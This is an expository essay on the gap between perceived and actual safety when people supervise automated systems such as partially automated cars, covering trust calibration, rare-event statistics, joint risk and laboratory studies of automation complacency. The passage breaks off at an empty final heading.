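# Perceived and Actual Safety in Human Trust of Automated Systems

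## What perceived safety and actual safety mean, and how the gap is measured

People who use automated systems, such as an aircraft's autopilot or a car that steers itself, form a sense of how safe those systems are. That sense can differ greatly from the rate at which people come to harm. On the night of 24 February 2024, a driver in San Antonio, Texas, was using a hands-free mode that steered his Ford and held its speed at about 75 mph. He was looking mostly at the navigation screen. Neither he nor the car braked or swerved before the Ford hit a Honda stopped in his lane, and the Honda's driver died.

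*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs a crash involving a Ford. Ford had designed the car's cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the road for about a second at most. Two weeks later, he told Ford's staff that he had definitely been paying attention.

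### Four terms

Perceived safety is how likely a person believes or feels harm to be while a system is in use. Actual safety is the rate and severity of the harm that the system and its user together produce. For example, a car that fails to detect one parked vehicle in fifty is safer with an alert driver than with one reading a map.

Most research on automated cars uses the definition of trust in *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which is the attitude that a system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act, or following its advice, without checking. Someone relies on an AI assistant, an AI model that answers questions or gives advice, by acting on its answer unchecked. An AI agent is a model that takes actions itself, such as running commands or changing files. Relying on an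 agent can mean clicking "allow" on an approval prompt, the request to permit its next action, without reading it.

Lee and See distinguished the attitude of trust from behaviour because people do not always act according to their trust. Earlier authors had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or even the state of risk created by one's own actions. Lee and See organised these definitions using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often don't allow it. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. An overloaded operator may hand a task to a system they think poorly of. Inferring trust from behaviour alone would misjudge both operators.

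Trust and perceived safety are harder to distinguish. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), in *I will raise my hand and say ‘I over-trust Autopilot’*, interviewed 103 users of partially automated cars and asked about the two separately. They propose that trust is a judgement and that perceived safety is a feeling that follows from it, but interviewing each person once can't establish that order, and they call for experiments to test it. Interviewees with physical or visual impairments said they felt safer with the automation on than when driving manually. They were comparing the system with their own driving, so someone could feel this way without thinking highly of the system.

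Trust can also rise while the system stays the same. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023), a review by researchers at several universities and BMW, describes an on-road study of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Fifteen people new to the system read the manual and then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust ratings rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. They tended to forget limits of the system that they never encountered on the road. Conversely, if a software update makes a system worse at detecting parked cars, the risk changes immediately, but trust doesn't change until somebody notices.

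### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See drew it as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. The diagonal represents good calibration. Overtrust, which exceeds what the system can do, lies above the diagonal, and distrust, which falls short of it, lies below.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Without good resolution, a person can be right on average and still be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose a system handles 99% of hazards by day and 81% at night, and its user meets equally many of each but always expects it to handle 90%. His expectation matches the system's average, but he distrusts the system by nine points during the day and overtrusts it by nine points at night. In Lee and See's terms, his resolution is poor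 because a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust (here, a single value).

Specificity concerns what a person's trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts particular functions to different degrees, perhaps the lane-keeping a lot and the detection of parked cars very little. With high temporal specificity, trust rises and falls with the system's capability as conditions change. This can be hard to achieve. A driver with ideal specificity would have trusted the Ford's cruise control less once the car passed 65 mph, but even a careful reader of the owner's manual would not have learned of that cut-off, because the manual did not mention it.

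Trust and capability have no common unit, so nobody can say exactly where the diagonal on the graph runs. *Trust in automated vehicles* accepts this, and argues that researchers in practice assess calibration rather than compute it, and that the assessment tells them more about why and when people use automation. That seems fair, but it means that a finding of overtrust rests partly on the researcher's judgement, which is easy to make after a crash.

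### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation and "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing it. Misuse can take the form of automation complacency, where a person checks a system less than its failure rate warrants and so misses failures, or automation bias, where a person follows an automated recommendation over other evidence that contradicts it. Lee and See later wrote that overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse.

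Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of hazards and goes off wrongly in 1% of safe moments, and one moment in a thousand is hazardous. In 100,000 moments, the alarm would catch 99 of the 100 hazards and give 999 false alarms in the 99,900 safe moments. About one alarm in eleven would be real, so a driver who starts ignoring it or switches it off is responding to experience. Ford gave a similar concern as its reason for the 65 mph cut-off, saying that at high speed the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that braking for nothing endangers the traffic behind.

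Automation abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people involved, leaving them whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A firm that automates nine tenths of a job and has someone watch a screen in case the remaining tenth comes up has arguably committed abuse before that person makes any mistake. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so errors attributed to careless users may be partly due to careless design.

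### Two questions about the gap

Being right about the automation is different from being safe with it, but the two are easily confused. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), for instance, describes calibrated trust as an exact match with the system's capabilities and performance, then treats the absence of misuse and disuse as a sign of calibrated trust. If that were generally so, correcting people's beliefs would be enough to correct their behavior.

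The San Antonio driver's case suggests that people can rely too much on an automated system even when they understand its limits. The NTSB cited signs that he understood what the hands-free system did and where its limits lay, but still attributed his inattention to overreliance. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker similarly found in their interviews that a correct mental model of the automation did not guarantee proper use. The driver quoted in their title admits to overtrusting the system and using it too liberally, and had not stopped despite knowing this.

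People can also misjudge automation and still be safe. A driver who thinks a self-steering car is far worse than it is, and so never looks away from the road, is probably very safe. Joint risk determines how safe a supervised system is. It is the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the chance that the supervisor does not catch the failure. Trust affects this risk only by changing how people behave.

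### The levels of driving automation

How much a user's mistake matters depends on the user's role. In cars, the standard scheme for describing that role is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles.

| Level | SAE's name | The person's job while the feature is on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Drive |
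| 1 | Driver Assistance | Drive, with sustained help in either steering or speed |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Watch the road throughout and step in, while the car steers and controls speed |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | None, within the area or conditions the system is built for |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | None, wherever a human driver could cope |

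SAE International's automation levels apply to the feature in use, and one car can offer features at several levels. A level describes the role that the design gives a person, regardless of what that person is actually doing. Under SAE's definitions, a driver who stops watching still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. Taking the hands off the wheel doesn't raise the level. Ford's hands-free mode, BlueCruise, for example, is partial automation (Level 2). Automatic emergency braking is outside the scheme because it acts only briefly.

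Most of the evidence on cars concerns Level 2 and driverless operation (Level 4), in which the car does all the driving within a defined area with no human supervisor on board. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that overtrust is the more serious worry at lower levels of automation and distrust at higher levels, because a passenger with no duty to take over has few ways to misuse the system. This is right about how passengers behave, but it has no bearing on how often the car crashes.

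### Measuring the two sides

Researchers usually measure perceived safety and trust by asking people to rate how safe they feel or how much they trust a system, with a single question or a longer questionnaire, ideally before first use and repeatedly afterwards. Ratings are easy to collect and are the most direct measure of an attitude, but they poorly predict how well a given person will supervise a system. Lee and See recount an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to score people's general tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught only 18.7%, although the scores would suggest the opposite.

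Researchers also measure behaviour, such as how often people look at the road, whether they switch the system on, and how quickly they take over. Some studies add bodily signals such as skin conductance. *Trust in automated vehicles* covers one driving study that found a strong relationship between reported trust and how often drivers checked on the automation, so ratings and glances can agree. But a glance is only a proxy for attention. The Ford's driver monitoring system, which used sensors and alerts to check whether the driver was paying attention, restarted its five-second timer whenever it detected a look at the road, even one of 0.2 seconds. It classed the driver as attentive, with medium to high confidence, in the five seconds before impact.

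To measure actual safety, researchers can count failures and see how many the supervisor catches. Real failures may be too rare for this, so researchers often use seeded faults, which are failures planted on purpose to measure how often supervisors notice. The count is then reliable only if the faults are realistic and the supervisors don't expect them. Crash rates are the closest measure of actual safety. They require records of crashes and of the miles driven with the system on, plus a fair comparison, such as similar drivers on similar roads without it. Even the crash records are unreliable. The NTSB judged that the federal data on crashes with partial automation were probably incomplete, and Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks late, from the driver's post on an online forum.

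The gap between perceived and actual safety can't be found by subtracting a rate of two crashes per million miles from a trust rating of 6 out of 7, because the two figures measure different things as well as having different units. The rating records one person's attitude to a machine at one moment. The crash rate covers many pairs of people and machines over a long period, and it reflects both the failures that drivers caught and those they missed. A better approach is to ask users for a prediction that can be checked, such as how many of 100 parked cars the system would brake for, and then run the test. The difference between the prediction and the result shows only whether the user is right about the automation. Finding out whether the user and the automation are safe together requires counting the failures that neither catches.

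The invented figures below compare perceived and actual safety. Three people have the same Level 2 system, which would fail 100 times per million miles of use. Every failure that the driver misses causes a crash, and there are no other crashes while the system is on. Driving by hand leads to two crashes per million miles.

| User | Failures expected per million miles of use | Failures met per million miles driven | Share missed | Crashes per million miles driven |
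|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 100 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Overtrusting | 10 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Distrusting | 500 | 0 (keeps the system off) | n/a | 2 |

If the calibrated user got bored and began to miss 5% of failures, crashes in the top row would rise from one to five, even though the expectation of 100 failures would still be exactly right.

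## Why long experience without failure says little about rare dangers

The Level 2 system in those figures fails once in 10,000 miles on average. A driver who covers 15,000 miles with it, roughly a year's driving, still has about a 22% chance of meeting no failures. That driver will probably come to feel safe, but a year without failures is weak evidence that the system is safe.

### The rule of three

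Suppose a system has probability p of failing on each use, whatever happened on earlier uses. Its chance of getting through n uses without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a record without failures, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on p.

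Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credited the rule to Hanley and recommended it to doctors and surgeons for samples larger than 30. At exactly 30, the rule gives 10% and the full calculation gives 9.5%. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a disaster can rule out only disaster rates above 3%, and a 3% rate would be appalling for a routine operation.

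If each mile counts as one use, the driver's 15,000 uneventful miles rule out only failure rates above 3 in 15,000, or one failure per 5,000 miles.

Ordinary driving is far safer than that. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) that there were 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion miles, or one per 533,000 miles. Many crashes involve several vehicles, so the rate for each vehicle is higher. The National Safety Council (NSC) lists 10.9 million vehicles in those crashes, or one crash per 301,000 miles for each vehicle. NSC's own estimate, which includes crashes not reported to the police, is one per 141,000 miles. Deaths are much rarer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) gives 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half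 of 2026, or one per 98 million miles.

The driver's bound of one in 5,000 miles is therefore about 60 times the rate at which ordinary cars have police-reported crashes, and nearly 20,000 times the death rate. The driver would need about 900,000 crash-free miles, or 60 years at 15,000 miles a year, to bring the bound down to the ordinary crash rate. Suppose that a self-steering car crashed ten times as often as an ordinary one, about once per 30,000 miles. About 61% of its drivers would still get through their first 15,000 miles without a crash, compared with 95% of drivers in ordinary cars. A crash-free year is only about 1.6 times as likely in the ordinary car, so it is weak evidence that a car is as safe as an ordinary one.

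The bound of one failure every 5,000 miles is an upper limit on the failure rate and a poor estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds to be conservative can backfire when they feed into later decisions, and recommends combining all the available information instead. Suppose the driver knows that other cars with the same system failed three times in a million miles. Adding the driver's own 15,000 miles without a failure makes that three in 1,015,000. This lowers the estimated rate by only 1.5%, even though the driver's own year probably feels like the best evidence there is.

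The rule also requires independent events with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out, and driving doesn't meet those conditions. For example, a driver gets evidence about the 65 mph cut-off in Ford's cruise control only by coming up behind a stopped car above that speed. Someone who has never done so has no evidence about the cut-off, however many miles they have driven. Even after six successful stops, a failure rate of up to 39% would be plausible (by the full formula, because six is too few for the shortcut). A software update can also immediately make much of the old record irrelevant.

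### The miles a fleet needs

Pooling the records of many cars helps, but the distances needed are still enormous. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far fully autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they do no worse than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

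That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, a fleet has to have about 96 deaths, since the relative margin of error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. To show that the fleet is better than human drivers, the distance depends on the size of its advantage:

n = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²

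Here H is the human death rate and λ is the fleet's. The value 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the fleet's death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, n is about 11 billion miles. Small improvements take far more miles to prove because the advantage is squared in the denominator, so a 5% advantage would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety against death by test driving alone before selling the cars. Less severe outcomes happen more often, so demonstrating safety against them takes fewer miles. With no failures, 3.9 million miles would be enough for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, just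 under the shortest distance that would be enough for deaths. But a single owner still forms trust over about 15,000 miles.

### Decisions from experience

Experiments suggest that people don't use sums like these to discount an uneventful year of driving, though in principle they could. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen and pressed them as often as they liked to see what each paid, before choosing one to play for real money.

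In one pair of options, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse, with an average loss of 3.2 points. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the students who read the odds, but by only 28% of those who had learned by pressing buttons.

Small samples explain much of this. The median student pressed the buttons 15 times, or about seven times per button. With seven presses, there is a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up 10% of the time. Across all the problems, 78% of students in the button group saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the large loss, all 12 students who saw that loss less often than expected chose the gamble, compared with only six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as expected.

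Students also gave more weight to recent payoffs. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's presses into an earlier and a later half, and predicted the student's choice from the average payoff in each. Predictions from the later half were correct for 75% of choices, compared with 59% for the earlier half. A rare event is usually not a recent one, so relying on recent payoffs would lead people to underweight it even after a large sample.

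Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, describe an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the experiment's result to sampling error. On this account, the students may have weighed what they saw sensibly but not seen enough. Barron and Ursino argue that the underweighting goes beyond this. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour for a driver who has never met a failure, but they differ for a driver who met one three years ago. If sampling error were the only cause, that driver would still give the failure proper weight.

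Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20% or less as rare, but one crash in 301,000 miles is far rarer, and rarer events make the sampling problem worse. At that crash rate, about 95% of drivers have no crash in 15,000 miles and see a rate of zero. Nearly all of the other 5% have one crash and see a rate 20 times too high. Hardly anyone's own record is close to the true rate, and most make driving look safer than it is.

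People who learn about a danger from a description tend to make the opposite error and give rare events too much weight. In an example from Hertwig and colleagues, a parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor has vaccinated many children and probably never seen it happen. The two can disagree about the vaccine even though they have access to the same statistics. People who use a self-steering car every day may differ in a similar way from people who have only read about its crashes, although news stories rarely give the odds.

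### Joint risk

So far the calculation has treated failures as though the driver had no part in them. Joint risk brings the driver in, and can be written as

R = f × m

where f is the rate of failures that need a human to step in, and m is the chance that the human misses one. R measures only how often failures go uncaught, so comparing harm also requires knowing how bad they are.

Suppose a manufacturer improves a Level 2 system so that the driver must intervene once every 10,000 miles instead of once every 1,000. Drivers respond by watching less, and the share of failures they miss rises from 2% to 30%. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier table.

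| | Before the improvement | After the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Failures needing the driver (f) | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1 in 10,000 miles |
| Share the driver misses (m) | 2% | 30% |
| Uncaught failures (R) | 1 in 50,000 miles | 1 in 33,000 miles |
| Failures met in 15,000 miles | 15 | 1.5 |
| Chance of no uncaught failure in 15,000 miles | 74% | 64% |

The driver encounters a tenth as many failures in the new version, yet R rises by half. Drivers easily notice that they intervene once or twice a year instead of 15 times, but they can hardly see the extra danger, because most of them get through the year without an uncaught failure in either version. So a driver who trusts the new version more has correctly noticed that the automation improved, but is wrong to think that using it is safer.

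If f falls by a factor of k, R falls only if m rises by a factor of less than k. Here k is 10 and m started at 2%, so the improvement would have made driving safer as long as drivers missed fewer than 20% of failures.

The driver's miss rate, m, starts at 2% and can't exceed 100%, so it can rise at most fiftyfold. Once the system fails less than once in 50,000 miles, it is safer than the original arrangement even if the driver is asleep. Improving the automation therefore risks making driving less safe in the middle range, where the system is reliable enough that the driver stops paying attention but still fails too often to go unsupervised.

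In the formula, m must be the share of failures that the driver misses, which can differ a lot from the share of time spent looking away. Suppose a system fails once per 10,000 miles by day and ten times per 10,000 miles at night, and a tired driver misses 2% of failures by day and 20% at night. With equal mileage in each, the average failure rate is 5.5 per 10,000 miles and the simple average of the miss rates is 11%. Multiplying these averages gives 0.6 uncaught failures per 10,000 miles, but the true figure is 1.0 because most failures happen at night, when the driver misses a larger share of them.

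The formula also applies to an AI agent that asks for approval. In this case, f is the rate at which the agent proposes harmful actions, and m is the chance that the user allows one.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The worked example assumes that m rises when f falls. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic argument for this, focusing on process plants with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge wrote that designers who consider operators unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks the designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually monitoring the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

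People are bad at keeping watch. Bainbridge cited laboratory work by Mackworth showing that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She added that operators will not monitor automation effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working.

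Taking over also gets harder. Physical skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge described manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. The takeover comes when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. The automation may even have hidden the problem by correcting for it until it no longer could.

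Frequent failures, by contrast, keep an operator in practice. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. In the formula, every failure that engineers remove lowers f but tends to raise m, because the operator loses a chance to practise. She thought that making the computer fail more often to restore this practice would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. She preferred a period of manual control in each shift or, if that wasn't possible, time on a simulator.

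These arguments give good reasons to expect m to rise as automation improves, but they don't establish how much, and the break-even condition depends on the size of the rise. If removing nine tenths of the failures only doubles the miss rate, R falls by 80%. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* showed through case studies in three fields that the ironies had persisted while technology became faster and more reliable. This supports the expectation that m rises, but measuring how much requires experiments that count missed failures.

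The value of m can also rise even if the driver stays just as alert. Engineers tend to fix the easy failures first, and if the remaining ones are sudden or hard to recognise, the driver will miss a larger share of them.

### Risk compensation

Bainbridge's operators fail even when they try to pay attention, but economists and psychologists have proposed that people also choose to take more risks when something makes them safer. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that US car safety rules had not reduced road deaths overall, because better-protected drivers drove more dangerously and endangered pedestrians. The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further in 1982 with his theory of risk homeostasis, in which people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive matches it.

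In its strong form, the theory implies that safer equipment makes no lasting difference unless people's target level of risk changes. This is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's figures, which show that US road deaths fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1975 to 1.19 in 2024. Deaths per 100,000 people also fell, from about 21 to about 12, so Wilde could not fully explain the decline by replying that people used the extra safety to drive further. Many other things changed over those decades, including medical care, so the fall can't all be due to safer cars. But Kalra and Paddock attribute much of the decline between 1994 and 2013 to vehicle design, and design could not have had that effect if drivers had cancelled out every improvement. Defenders of the theory can always say that the target fell too, but a theory that allows this answer rules out very little.

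Partial compensation remains plausible, and a driver who picks up a phone because the car is steering may be an example. But even full compensation would not produce the rise in risk in the worked example. A driver who judged the risk correctly and wanted to hold it constant would let m rise from 2% to 20%, the break-even point. It could reach 30% if, for example, the driver underestimated the remaining risk, or tried to watch the road but couldn't keep it up.

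## Laboratory experiments on people who monitor automation

Laboratory experiments can test Bainbridge's argument that people will miss a larger share of failures as automation improves. In the classic study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a flight simulation in two experiments.

### Steady and changing reliability

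Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had already set out the method of the main experiment. Twenty-four adults did three jobs at once, in four sessions of 30 minutes. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, and switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at the right level. The third job was watching four gauges, though automation did much of this monitoring. A pointer drifted off centre sixteen times every ten minutes. If the automation caught the fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it within four seconds. If the automation missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key.

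The automation caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) in every ten-minute block for six participants and nine (56.25%) in every block for another six. It alternated between the two rates for the remaining twelve. The researchers told all the participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

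In practice sessions without automation, both groups spotted faults at a similarly high rate. After about 20 minutes with the automation on, people whose automation had steady reliability did substantially worse than people whose automation had changing reliability. The changing-reliability group caught more than 80% of the automation's failures from the fifth block on, while the steady group's rate stayed low. When the researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the steady group improved but never matched the other group.

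The experiment rules out two simple explanations for the changing-reliability group's better monitoring. Both groups had an average of 4.5 failures to catch per block, so that group didn't just get more practice. It also did no worse with the joystick or the fuel, so it didn't neglect those tasks to monitor better. Parasuraman and colleagues explained the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer, that people form a fixed view of something when they first meet it and don't revisit that view if it keeps behaving the same way.

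People monitored the automation very efficiently when they had no other task, whether its reliability was steady or changing. So the failures were easy enough to see, and people missed them because they had other tasks. This is consistent with the half-hour limit on attention that Mackworth found, because his limit applied when very little happened, and these gauges showed a fault about every 38 seconds.

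An earlier experiment by Thackray and Touchstone fits the same account. In their two-hour air traffic control simulation, described in Prinzel's *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (2002), an automated aid failed once early and once late. Participants were slower to respond to the first failure but faster on the second, which is the opposite of growing complacency. Parasuraman and colleagues thought this was because the session was fairly short and the participants had only one task.

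The two steady groups did not differ significantly in detection rate, although one had seven failures to catch per block and the other only two. But each group had only six people, so a large rise in the miss rate could easily have gone unnoticed. If individual detection rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 32 points either way. If people do miss the same share of failures with both levels of automation, the better automation lowers joint risk, because it leaves two sevenths as many failures uncaught.

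### Moving the display, and making failures rarer

In the first experiments the gauges sat at the edge of the screen, so people may have missed failures just because they were looking at the middle. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre and tested 12 people who were not pilots. For six of them the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5%, and for the other six it alternated between 87.5% and 56.25%. Monitoring was again poor when reliability was steady and better when it changed.

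Singh and colleagues concluded that a central display cannot prevent the problem. Their experiment slightly strengthens the evidence for the original effect, but its evidence on display location is weaker than their conclusion suggests. All 12 participants apparently had the central display, so their results can only be compared with those of other people in earlier experiments. A central display might have reduced the effect without eliminating it.

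Even the better automation in these experiments failed 12 times an hour. The Level 2 system in the earlier worked example fails once in 10,000 miles, or once in 200 hours at 50 mph, which is 2,400 times less often. The experiments therefore can't establish the miss rate for such a system. The laboratory figure may be too low, because frequent failures keep people alert and the participants knew to expect some. It may also be too high, because students using a joystick have much less to lose than drivers.

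Molloy and Parasuraman moved closer to real conditions in 1996 by including only one failure in a session. People with a complex job were less likely to notice it when it came late in the session than when it came early. Because each participant in this design supplies only one yes or no, measuring the detection rate precisely takes many people. If half of 100 participants notice the failure, the margin of error on that 50% is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 12 participants it is about 28.

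### Errors of omission and commission

The gauge-watching experiments count only failures in which the automation gives no warning, but an automated aid can also give wrong instructions. Skitka measured both kinds of failure in *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier and others. In the main experiment, published in 1999, Skitka and colleagues gave 80 students a simulated flight with 100 events that needed a response, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half the students had an aid that announced each event and recommended what to do, while the other half had only the instruments.

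The aid failed 12 times. Six of these times it stayed silent, and a student who then did nothing made an error of omission. The other six times it recommended something that the instruments contradicted, and a student who followed the recommendation made an error of commission. Skitka had told the students with the aid that it could fail in both ways and that the instruments were always right.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
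|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six where the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | n/a |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65% of the time, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions. These commission errors are a clear case of automation bias, because the contradicting evidence was on the same screen and the students knew that evidence was reliable.

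Yet the students with the aid did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the events that it handled properly and about six fewer on the events where it failed. Whether they were safer depends on how serious the events were, which the experiment didn't vary. If the 12 failures had been the dangerous events and the other 88 routine, the aid would have made the flight more dangerous even though it improved the students' scores.

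In another experiment, Skitka tested 48 pairs and 48 people working alone, and the pairs did not do significantly better on either kind of error. Pairs and individuals together missed an average of 31% of silent events. If two people each missed events at that rate independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The second member of each pair also had arithmetic problems to solve, so both people were busy while they shared the monitoring.

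### Automating more of the task

Automation can also take over more of a task without becoming more or less reliable. An aid might only gather information, or it might also interpret the information, choose an action and carry it out. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments measured how the degree of automation correlated with performance, using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. The average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the job by hand.

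The trade-off was stronger where the automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions. The correlations there were +0.68 and −0.90, but they come from at most six experiments. A plausible reason for the stronger trade-off is that people who still have to choose an action must keep track of what is going on.

A miss rate can't be calculated from these correlations. The analysts ranked conditions by which differences were statistically significant, so a large effect and a small one could count the same. The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results carry over to complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and that designers should study them directly instead of deducing how operators will perform from laboratory data. Their argument doesn't seem to justify ignoring the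 trade-off, but it is a good reason not to treat −0.34 as a forecast for a control room.

### Whether missing a failure proves complacency

So far, "complacency" has mostly meant missing failures. Moray and Inagaki objected to this in 2000 because someone with three tasks sometimes has to look away from the gauges, and even the best possible division of attention will miss some failures. In their view, operators are complacent only if they monitor less often than the optimal rate. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about accident investigations, quotes them as writing that the label serves "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault. Alberdi et al. (2009) similarly object to the term "over-reliance", which they think leads organisations to retrain people when the cause may lie elsewhere.

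A simple model makes the objection concrete. Suppose one glance takes in all four gauges, a fault stays visible for ten seconds, and the participant glances at regular intervals of T seconds, where T is at least ten. The chance of catching any one failure is 10/T. In a ten-minute block with F failures, the participant makes 600/T glances and catches 10F/T failures, so

catches per glance = (10F/T) ÷ (600/T) = F/60

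Catching one failure takes 30 glances when there are two failures per block, and about nine when there are seven. If each glance worsens performance on the joystick task, a sensible person with the more reliable automation may decide that 30 glances are too many, and will then miss failures without being complacent.

The same model also gives a reason to doubt that the participants monitored optimally. A person who weighs the benefits and drawbacks of looking should look more often when there are seven failures per block than when there are two. Someone whose automation alternates in reliability should fall in between on average. In the 1992 report, however, the two steady groups performed alike, and the changing-reliability group beat both. Sensitivity to the failure rate doesn't explain that pattern, although the groups were too small to rule it out.

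There is also no way to calculate how often participants in that experiment should have looked at the automated task. They were told to concentrate on the other two tasks, but not how many points of joystick accuracy a missed fault was worth.

Parasuraman and Manzey replied in a 2010 review. They largely accepted that complacency means monitoring below some standard, and argued that researchers can measure this directly. Bahner and colleagues had done so in 2008 by identifying the readings people needed to verify a computer's diagnosis and recording which ones they looked at. Participants often acted on the diagnosis without checking all the necessary readings. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, that it appears when other tasks compete for attention, and that practice alone does not remove it.

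This answers the charge that researchers infer complacency only from its results. It doesn't fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because checking every reading needed to prove a diagnosis may not be optimal. If diagnoses are almost always right and checking is slow, skipping a reading can be reasonable.

Ordinary learning may also be enough to produce the complacency effect, so people who show it may be neither optimal nor complacent in any moral sense. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation built from simple learning units. The simulation had no attitude towards the automation, yet it reproduced both the basic complacency effect and the benefit of changing reliability. This explanation fits the finding of Hertwig and colleagues that people lean on their recent experience.

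The dispute matters for assigning blame and choosing remedies, but much less for actual safety, because a missed failure does the same harm whether or not the operator divided their glances sensibly. However, if the operator's monitoring is already close to optimal, telling them to be more careful will only move the errors to another task.

### How well trust ratings predict monitoring

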